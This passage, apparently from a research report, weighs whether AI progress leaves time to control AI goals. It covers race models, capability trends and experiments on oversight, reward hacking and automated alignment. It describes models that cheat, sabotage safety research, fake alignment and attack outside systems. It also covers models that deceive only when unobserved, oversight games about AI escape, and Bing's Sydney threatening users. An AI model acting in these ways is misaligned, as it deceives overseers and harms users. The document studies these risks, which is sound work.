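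Gan's dates are much less certain than his argument, because he chose the countries' payoffs for illustration. He also assumed a milder danger than in his takeoff model. If a race has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather stay paused than race against a cheat, so its threat to resume racing isn't credible for the first six months, and the pause works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If the takeoff risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the countries gain so little from pausing that they stop paying for monitoring almost immediately. A 32 percent chance of getting caught may deter a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but one that cheated anyway would get away with it about two times in three.

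### Knowing a rival's position and seeing its choices

Information helps rivals hold back in most of these results, but in the racing model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's ability. The difference comes mostly from timing. Teams in that model choose their precautions only once, so they can't respond when a rival cuts safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep choosing, so a firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up too. Because both firms expect this, each gains less by speeding up first.

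Knowing how capable a rival is can therefore encourage racing, while seeing what the rival does can discourage it. In practice, people often learn both at once. An evaluator's report on an internal model might show that a company has kept to the agreed pace but is only three weeks behind. Inspectors could reduce this problem by reporting how much computing power a company has used for training while keeping its test results private. But complete secrecy would have drawbacks even under the older model, since Armstrong and colleagues noted that it can obstruct the trust rivals need to reach agreements.

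### What the models leave out

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms know where the safety threshold is and how dangerous it is to exceed it. Real companies know neither, and they disagree. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models several players who face a disaster if they exceed an unknown limit. They all end up taking the same amount of risk, and only the most reckless player determines which amounts are stable. One company that dismissed the danger could therefore undo the restraint of all the others. But Polborn also finds that adding competitors beyond two makes them less reckless. Gan found the opposite for racing companies, so the effect of having many teams on voluntary restraint is unsettled.

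People may also respond less to danger than these calculations require. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, at three levels of maximum risk. Falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice. On the other hand, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model consider only the profits they themselves would lose in a disaster. Executives who also cared about everyone else's losses would slow down sooner.

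Fudenberg and Koh's main model assumes that safety progress continues at the same rate *g* whatever the firms do. This is the model's most important limitation for studying learning time, because real companies do much of the safety research themselves, with staff and computing power that they could use to build stronger models. A company that slowed down could move some of both to safety, which would raise *g* and make pacing more attractive to everyone. But each company also benefits from safety research that its rivals publish, so each has a reason to leave the work to the others.

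If the remaining faults show up only in stronger AI, the safety threshold would stop rising during a pause. The firms would then give up profit without learning how to go further safely, so they would have little reason to keep waiting.

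## Measurements of how smooth progress is and how close the teams are

The racing models mostly assume that capability rises without jumps and that rivals are a few months apart. Hanson's first two premises are similar claims about the real world, which researchers can now compare with several years of data.

### The length of tasks AI can finish

METR tests AI systems mainly on software tasks, and it grades each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR defines a system's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time. The researchers fit a curve to each system's results:

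log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂(*t*)

*p* is the system's chance of finishing a task that takes a person time *t*, *a* is the system's ability, and *b* is how sharply its chances fall as tasks get longer. When *p* is one half, the left-hand side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*). The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them, since AI is usually several times faster than people at the tasks it can do. The chance of success can still vary between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and on tasks close to that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

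METR first found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with more long tasks, put the doubling time at 196 days for the whole period, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months. GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

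A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows a little under fourfold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold. If the latest rate continued through an 18-month takeoff, the horizon would go from one working week to thirty-two working weeks. No single model has broken the exponential trend, which supports Hanson's first premise, but growth this fast doesn't leave much calendar time, even if it is smooth.

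The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. But an error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. In January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the times for the rest. It put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. With a range that wide, the chart cannot show whether a model is twice as able as its predecessor or no better.

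Equal steps on the chart can also represent unequal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 systems on 228 tasks, using which systems solved each task to estimate how hard it was for AI. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that longer tasks may include other ranges where difficulty barely rises with task length, which would make a small improvement look large, or ranges where it rises sharply, which would make a large improvement look small.

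In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam argues that the chart greatly overstates what AI can do in practice. He compared estimates based on METR's work with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real one and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most research. If Naam is right, people have longer than the chart suggests before AI can run big projects alone. But some dangerous work, such as hacking into a network, is as easy to score as METR's tasks.

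### Changes of pace

The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, roughly twice as fast as before. The change came when companies began to sell "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports the same acceleration on other measures, but not on WeirdML, a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies hadn't been training models for those conditions.

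A second change appeared in 2026, in pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Researchers compute the loss by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each word or piece of a word in a text it hasn't seen, then averaging the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that gave every correct word a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor's loss would be zero.

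In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, measured on the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated for METR that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). This means the typical probability the models gave to the correct next piece of text used to rise by about 2 percent a year and now rises by about 17 percent a year.

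This looks like a break in smooth progress, but other measures don't show it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR found no matching break in Epoch AI's index or its own, and that the speed-up ranges from fourfold to tenfold depending on how researchers fit the trend. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear.

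Capability can also rise while loss stays about the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale. If that is Epoch AI's scale, the difference equals nearly a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Loss does not capture this stage, as Anthropic's chief science officer notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) interprets OpenAI's data the same way, because loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while the models improved greatly.

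One forum commenter, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the break occurred because OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied the research accumulated in that time all at once, in a model from about March 2026. If so, the discoveries were small and steady, and the jump came from putting them all into one large training run. Hanson's evidence about small innovations concerns the discoveries, but the people who have to control the resulting model face the whole jump.

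It also matters whether a company's models jumped once or started improving faster, because only faster improvement keeps shortening the time available. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rejects a jump alone as the explanation for Anthropic's recent progress. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that a jump with Mythos, a family of large Anthropic models, fits quite well if progress afterwards was also 1.63 times as fast. The graph has so few models that it is hard to tell a jump from faster progress.

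METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli 2026) puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. In its model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI has the same effect as quadrupling the staff, progress roughly doubles. If the company also quadruples its computing power, progress quadruples. If the model is right, regulation that limited research computing power would slow progress considerably and give people more time to learn to control AI goals.

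### When a score jumps

The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, in March 2026. People could solve every environment, but the best AI models scored under 1 percent. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but that result isn't comparable with the March scores because the change of setup alone raised the model's score by almost 30 points.

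Progress was even more abrupt on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network. In December 2026, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had compromised the network in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The change is surprisingly large even though the two newer models had some advantages, including no active defenders and extra starting access from a setup error.

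Steady progress can produce a sudden jump in what a model can do. Suppose that breaking into a network takes fifty steps, and that one failed step ends the attempt. A model that fails one step in ten gets through about once in two hundred attempts, so ten test runs would probably all fail. A model that fails one step in a hundred gets through 61 percent of the time, and one that fails one step in a thousand gets through 95 percent of the time. Each model makes a tenth as many errors as the one before, so a count of failed steps would show a regular trend even though successful break-ins leap from almost none to most attempts.

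A pass-or-fail test can't show whether that happened here. The fall in OpenAI's loss suggests that its models really began to improve faster in 2026. Evaluators could find out more by scoring the individual steps, which would also give them some warning, as Kulveit wanted his tripwires to do.

The explanation is less comforting than it may seem, because steady progress in the steps leading up to a break-in won't reduce the damage to a real network. The same applies to the first critical try. If taking power from people requires many things to go right, an AI's chance of succeeding could stay near zero through years of gradual improvement and then rise steeply within one or two releases.

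### Jumps in earlier technologies

AI Impacts has collected historical cases to estimate how often technological progress jumps. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* lists ten events that each advanced at least one measure by more than a century's worth of progress at the previous rate, and 53 smaller or less certain jumps. The ten include the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic.

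AI Impacts searched for jumps, so its cases overstate how common they are among technologies in general. It still found only ten large ones in a few dozen histories, many covering centuries, which favours Hanson's view. But jumps are easier to find on some measures than on others. Nuclear weapons advanced explosive energy per kilogram by the equivalent of thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate, while AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar. Researchers now track AI on so many measures that a few large jumps are almost certain, so a jump on ARC-AGI-3 is weak evidence that general ability has jumped too. A jump on a single measure can still be important, as it was with nuclear weapons.

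### How close the teams are

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so these models show how far ability has spread beyond the leading companies. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. That October, Epoch AI had found a wider gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

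These gaps support the second premise, but they also mean that if a public closed model turns out to have a dangerous ability, people may have only three to seven months to prepare before anyone can download a similar model. A company can withdraw or repair its own model when it finds a fault, but it can't withdraw or repair copies that people have already downloaded.

The leading companies are closer still. The frontier on Epoch AI's index rises 15 points a year, so a gap in points can be converted into months. From 2024 until February 2026, OpenAI ranged from about a month and a half ahead of the frontier's trend line to almost six months behind it. Google DeepMind and Anthropic never fell much more than seven months behind. Meta was between 5 and 19 months behind, so even a company with enormous resources can drop out of the leading group. Part of each gap comes from release schedules,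 because a company's lag on this measure grows by a month every month until it releases a better model.

The leading company has also changed. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still being updated, that the acceleration of 2024 was OpenAI's alone. On this account, Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only in late 2025, and Anthropic then caught up and took the lead. The two companies may have gained from the same method, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, about a year apart, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice.

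That would be good evidence that ideas spread and leads don't last. It would also mean that a major method took about a year to have its full effect at a close competitor, which is longer than the public gaps suggest. During a takeoff of one to three years, a leader might not need to keep such a method exclusive for more than about a year.

### What outsiders can see

All of these gaps are between released models, and companies' best models are often unreleased. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). OpenAI's loss data include one such model, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes a further gap between that model and GPT-6.2. Cotra and colleagues left the internal model out of their trend.

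If the leading companies' internal models were four months ahead of their public ones, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be seven months behind the true frontier instead of three. The gap between two companies' internal models could also be much larger or smaller than the gap between their public ones. This uncertainty makes secret acceleration more tempting in Fudenberg and Koh's model and makes Hanson's second premise hard to check.

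Outside evaluators can help, but companies control much of what those evaluators may publish. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for its assessment, then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses would show competitors where it stood. Companies therefore have a competitive reason to hide the figures people would use to judge how much time they have.

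Keeping a model internal also delays what outsiders can learn from it, because customers can't report its faults and independent researchers can't test remedies on it. Researchers still need time after a release. One of METR's evaluations takes at least a week or two, and in May 2026 METR still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

### The order in which skills arrive

A single score also hides large differences between skills. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. If the spread were a thousandfold, a system that could do a 40-hour week of programming could do only about two and a half minutes of work in its weakest field.

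Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

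People can check whether a hack has worked, and researchers can check much of the work of making a model more capable by seeing whether the loss has fallen. It is much harder to check whether a model has the right goals. Designing good tests of AI is part of safety research, so METR's result is relevant to MacAskill's hope that each generation of AI will help people control the next. If present training methods continue to favour work that is easy to check, AI may speed up the building of stronger models for some time before it helps much in controlling them.

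The same weakness may slow capability research too. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect that AI will need good research taste, which is mostly judgment, before progress becomes very fast. Uneven skills can also make a dangerous system easier to catch, if it is very good at hacking but bad at planning. But two developers whose systems improve equally fast could have very different chances of learning to control AI goals in time, if one gets AI that can find faults in goals before it gets AI that can break out of a network, and the other gets them in the opposite order.

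### The missing measure

None of these measures shows how well people can control AI goals. A model whose goal is to help and a model that would take power if it got the chance could have the same loss, time horizon and ARC-AGI-3 score.

METR's data contain one hint, which is how often models cheat by getting a passing score without doing the task as intended. On tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged at least 16 percent of the scored successes illegitimate, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. But METR looks for cheating so that it can correct its capability scores, and a lower rate in a later model might only mean that the model had learned to cheat in ways that reviewers miss.

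The lack of a measure is a practical problem for pacing. Kaplan describes a proposal by Pachocki in which companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Lorica reports Anthropic's worry that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Even a better limit would still need a milestone. Companies can measure loss to several decimal places, but they have no comparable number for how well they control their models' goals.

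## Experiments on whether control of goals carries over to stronger models

Even without a general measure of control, researchers can test on a small scale whether a remedy that works on one model still works on a stronger model or after further training. None of these experiments involves an AI that could take power, so they can only cover the steps before the first critical try.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

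In 2023, researchers at OpenAI wanted to know whether people could supervise AI more capable than themselves. No such AI existed, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a weak model in the human's place. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. Then they trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. They scored each student by the performance gap recovered:

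PGR = (student − supervisor) / (perfectly supervised model − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60 percent of answers right, the perfectly supervised model gets 90 percent and the student gets 75 percent, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied all its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would score 0.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor. It recovered nearly 80 percent when the training also favored its own confident answers over the supervisor's labels.

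Results were much worse on the task closest to real alignment work, predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Companies use models that make this prediction, called reward models, to help train chatbots. Students usually recovered about 10 percent of the gap and almost never more than 20 percent.

Burns and colleagues also tried a version of the ladder MacAskill hopes for, in which each model supervises a slightly larger one. On chess puzzles, a ladder with two intermediate models worked better than having the smallest model supervise the largest directly, because the supervised models recovered much of a small performance gap but little of a large one. The ladder helped only slightly on language tasks, and not at all on reward modelling.

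The study differs from humans supervising superhuman AI in ways that could make the real problem harder. GPT-4 had learned from text by people who were good at these tasks, so the ability was probably easy to draw out, but no such text exists for superhuman abilities. Future models may also be very good at predicting what a human would say, making it easier for them to learn their supervisors' mistakes. And the study measured whether students gave correct answers, which is weak evidence of what a model would do if its goals conflicted with its supervisor's.

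*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical paper, traces the main limits to the quality of the supervisor and the training objective. It also warns against training a student for too long on weak labels. Burns and colleagues had already found that when the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors.

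### Oversight across a widening gap

The students in that study weren't trying to deceive anyone, but *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied oversight of models that were. It used four games between a guard and an opponent. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a killer among them. In Debate, a judge hears two debaters and tries to pick the one who is right. In Backdoor Code, the guard inspects a program for a flaw that the opponent has hidden. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional company's AI from escaping, while another model narrates the events.

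The researchers gave each model Elo ratings, as in chess, for its skill in each role. A player rated 400 points above its opponent should win about ten games in eleven. For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models answered better. They estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points stronger overall, with the best number of intermediate overseers. The estimates were 51.7 percent for Debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent for Wargames. The Debate figure is little better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Success generally became less likely as the gap in ability grew.

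Greater ability didn't always favour the opponent. In Debate and Wargames, stronger models made better guards but hardly better opponents. In Backdoor Code, opponents gained more from ability than guards did, but mainly because stronger models wrote more working programs, and they didn't hide the flaws in those programs any better.

Whether smaller steps help depends on whether the guard or its opponent has the easier job. Engels and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each step, because one failure makes the whole process fail. Suppose a guard has an 800-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. Against an opponent 800 points stronger overall, the guard has an even chance of success. Splitting that gap into four steps of 200 points raises the chance to 88 percent, but sixteen steps of 50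 points give only 81 percent, because the small risks at each step add up. If the opponent instead has a 100-point advantage at equal ability, the chance of crossing a 400-point gap is 5 percent in one step and 2 percent in two.

Gradual progress makes small steps possible, which helps a great deal, but only if misbehaviour is easier to find than to hide. Nobody knows whether this is true of the goals of very capable AI.

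When new generations appear more often, there are also more chances to fail. If each generation has a 5 percent chance of escaping control for good, the chance of at least one escape reaches 50 percent after about 14 generations. That takes about four and a half years if a new generation appears every four months, but just over a year if one appears every month.

These estimates come from simple games in which researchers told models to play a part. Pretending to escape is very different from escaping, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might behave differently. Engels and colleagues also tested only single steps of oversight. They calculated the results for multiple steps by assuming that the steps' outcomes were independent, but an overseer with a hidden fault could pass it on to the next model.

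### Cheating that spreads

Models sometimes learn to cheat on their tasks during reinforcement learning, which researchers call reward hacking. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. The models learned to cheat, but they also began to misbehave much more broadly, by sabotaging safety research, reasoning about harmful goals and faking agreement with their training.

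The most reliable remedy MacDiarmid and colleagues tried was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but its other behaviour doesn't get worse.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that a correct program would fail. They scored its behaviour in simulated situations, such as one in which it could expand its role by framing a colleague for misconduct. Models that had learned to cheat behaved clearly worse than those that hadn't. With inoculation prompts, models that cheated scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

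However, Jose and Stastny cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting on the models it tested. In related work from 2025, Anthropic researchers found that longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

Inoculation prompting also requires developers to control the training in which the cheating occurs. Jose and Stastny wanted a remedy that developers could apply beforehand and that would survive any later training. They trained Llama on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. This seemed to work, as the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended this view in debates and applied it to related questions.

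Jose and Stastny then trained the model on the coding problems, and it behaved worse than if they had done nothing beforehand. On a scale where higher scores mean more misbehaviour, the treated models scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while untreated models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The documents could create a new association, such as one between cheating and a particular ethical view, but they did not override the model's existing association between cheating and bad behaviour.

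This result is direct evidence against assuming that remedies carry over. A developer who tested the model before the final training would have concluded that the remedy had worked. The experiment used only one model and one set of documents, so larger models or different documents might give a different result. But Jose and Stastny also cite Korbak and colleagues, who found that the effects of early alignment training often disappear during later training.

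Reward hacking can also lead to other misbehaviour in a model close to the frontier. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus in 80 environments known to allow cheating. Anthropic had built these environments for its real training runs, where it works hard to prevent and detect reward hacking. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack in simulated security tests. Afterwards, it attacked outside systems in these tests to get the answers to its task, even when it had described those systems as real.

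The model looked well aligned in tests that had no obvious grader and offered no reward for misbehaving. The researchers found no sign that it had a goal of preserving itself or sabotaging research, so it was far from the AI that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Its goal seemed to be a high score on its current task, and it would do serious harm to get one. Qi and colleagues expect reward hacking to become harder to remove as models improve.

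### When a model recognises the test

Ordinary tests missed that model's fault because they gave it no reason to misbehave. A model may also behave well because it realises someone is testing it. This is a particular problem when developers train a model not to deceive people. If the model stops deceiving people in tests, the training may have changed its goals, or it may have taught the model to deceive only when it expects nobody to check.

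Suppose a model deceives people in 10 percent of cases when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, developers will measure a deception rate of 2 percent. If further training leaves its goals unchanged but raises recognition to 98 percent, the measured rate will fall to 0.2 percent, even though the model will deceive real users as often as before.

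*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that several common training remedies for the spread of misbehaviour can leave the misbehaviour in place but confine it to certain situations. Tests that don't include those situations will make the remedies look more complete than they are.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) judged in May 2026 that existing oversight methods largely work on today's systems. But it warned that they depend partly on models' limited ability to game evaluations, which may not last. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) added that models' visible reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what they do. Anthropic has acknowledged that its pre-release audits gave no warning of some severe misbehaviour discovered later.

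Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring test awareness as well as behaviour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did this in their experiments on larger models in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), and rejected any remedy that significantly raised test awareness. This helps only as long as researchers can tell when a model suspects a test.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

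If AI speeds up capability research, safety research will have to speed up too. Anthropic gives this as a reason to automate alignment research, and its researchers have tested how well current models can do that research.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues returned to the problem that Burns and colleagues had posed. They used a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion, and looked for better ways to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing their findings, and reached 0.97 in five days.

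The agents worked a combined 800 hours, at a total cost of about $18,000. If the two people worked eight-hour days, their total was 112 hours, about a seventh as much. But the agents got a far better result in less calendar time. Adding more agents is also much quicker than training more alignment researchers, which takes years.

The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another worked on mathematics and failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's full-scale training systems, it improved the result by only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they hadn't found a good way to draw out Sonnet's own judgments, and they tried only one.

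The agents also found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. The researchers had predicted none of these, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Wen and colleagues concluded that researchers should test the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. Such tests need correct answers to score against, which won't exist for many questions about a superhuman AI's goals.

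Chen and colleagues gave agents the broader job of reducing ten known faults, including deception, power-seeking and flattery of users. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on a small open-weight model and built on one another's results for up to 48 hours. The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on tests the agents had never seen.

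For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. But the people couldn't test and revise their proposals, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts. The experiment shows that agents can search through many ideas for about $4 an hour each, but not how much faster a whole safety team would work with their help.

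The test most relevant to MacAskill's ladder had a weaker model help align a stronger one. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's capability index. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet had raised the early version's alignment score to 65 percent. After Anthropic's full alignment training, the released version of Opus scored 72 percent.

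This experiment tested the ladder under favourable conditions. The two models were only two points apart on the index, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace, and the early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet also worked directly to improve the score that Chen and colleagues used to judge it, which covered only the ten faults. They didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further reinforcement learning, which Jose and Stastny's remedy did not survive.

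Agents that do safety research also need supervision. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from the cheating attempts. But they used Claude Opus 4.8 as both researcher and monitor, so a fault in its goals could have affected both roles. They also note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

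Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe what a complete ladder of this kind would require. At each step, people and the current AI would together estimate the chance that the next system was secretly pursuing its own goals. The first generation would have to be free of such goals, and each step would have to be small enough for the current generation to manage. People would also have to judge research that no test can score. Chen and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing faults they could already measure.

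### Which remedies carried over

The table compares what happened when researchers took a remedy beyond the setting where it first worked.

| Remedy | Where it first worked | Where researchers tried it next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods found by AI agents (Chen and colleagues) | Ten faults in small models | Models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | Still reduced the faults |
| Correcting a weak supervisor's labels (Wen and colleagues) | A small model, with a PGR of 0.78 | Claude Sonnet 4 | No clear gain |
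| A ladder of supervisors (Burns and colleagues) | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling | No gain |
| Inoculation prompting | Anthropic's models | Other models | Worked in one replication, failed in another |
| Documents approving of reward hacking (Jose and Stastny) | The model's stated beliefs | The same model after further training | Behaviour got worse |

Remedies carried over best when researchers could measure the fault directly and the new model was similar to the old one. Even a model 4.7 times larger is a modest step compared with the 10,000-fold growth in effective compute that Davidson expected during takeoff. Following one remedy through several generations of frontier models would test Hanson's expectation most directly, but none of these studies did that.

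The time needed to find a remedy also varied widely. Chen and colleagues' agents took two or three days, but their near-perfect score on a similar problem came more than two years after Burns and colleagues' study. The method that Wen and colleagues applied to a production model still needed more work. MacDiarmid and colleagues described the spread of reward hacking, and a remedy, in November 2025. Ten months later, Anthropic was renewing its efforts to fix the training environments that encourage misbehaviour. Anthropic (2026) also still found harmful behaviour that summer when it tested for it in simulations with frontier models from six developers.

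AI agents could shorten these delays, but Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may still improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could test a method with about 30 minutes of training, but some faults may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. Five agents working in parallel need 30 rounds to make 150 attempts. If each round took three days, the search would last three months, however quickly the agents thought of new ideas. More computing power would allow more attempts per round, but the agents would still have to wait for each round's results before using them in the next.

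Chen and colleagues point out that a fault may be too minor in weak models for anyone to have built a test for it, yet become dangerous in a stronger one. Agents can't work on such a fault until someone notices it, so the time they save people on known faults may be most valuable if people spend it looking for unknown ones.

<!-- Note for the editor: this section leaves out the 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research results, including the before-and-after rates. The researcher's note says that the study's paper is marked not to be used and that citing OpenAI's announcement (S9) needs your confirmation. If you confirm it, the results belong under "When a model recognises the test". -->

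## Failures seen in released and tested systems

Hanson expects most problems with AI to appear early and on a small scale, so that people can deal with them one at a time. Many people have used chatbots since late 2022, and there are now some real failures to compare with that expectation. Three episodes, from 2023, 2025 and 2026, are known in enough detail to show how people noticed the fault, how long the repair took, whether the fault came back and what the developer learned about its cause.

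### Bing's "Sydney"

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users. The chatbot ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, and Microsoft called it Sydney internally. Within days, users were publishing conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. It insisted to one user that the year was still 2022, and it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

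Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges, because the chatbot mostly went wrong in long ones. The limit stopped most of the trouble, and the company gradually raised it. Microsoft's chief technology officer told Roose that no laboratory could have discovered such behaviour. But in November 2022, someone in an earlier trial had complained on a Microsoft support forum about the chatbot's rude replies.

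Microsoft said that long conversations could confuse the model and that it tended to pick up its user's tone, but the company never published a full account of the cause. A year later, after Microsoft had renamed the chatbot Copilot, users found a prompt that led it to demand their worship. Microsoft called this an exploit and added more precautions.

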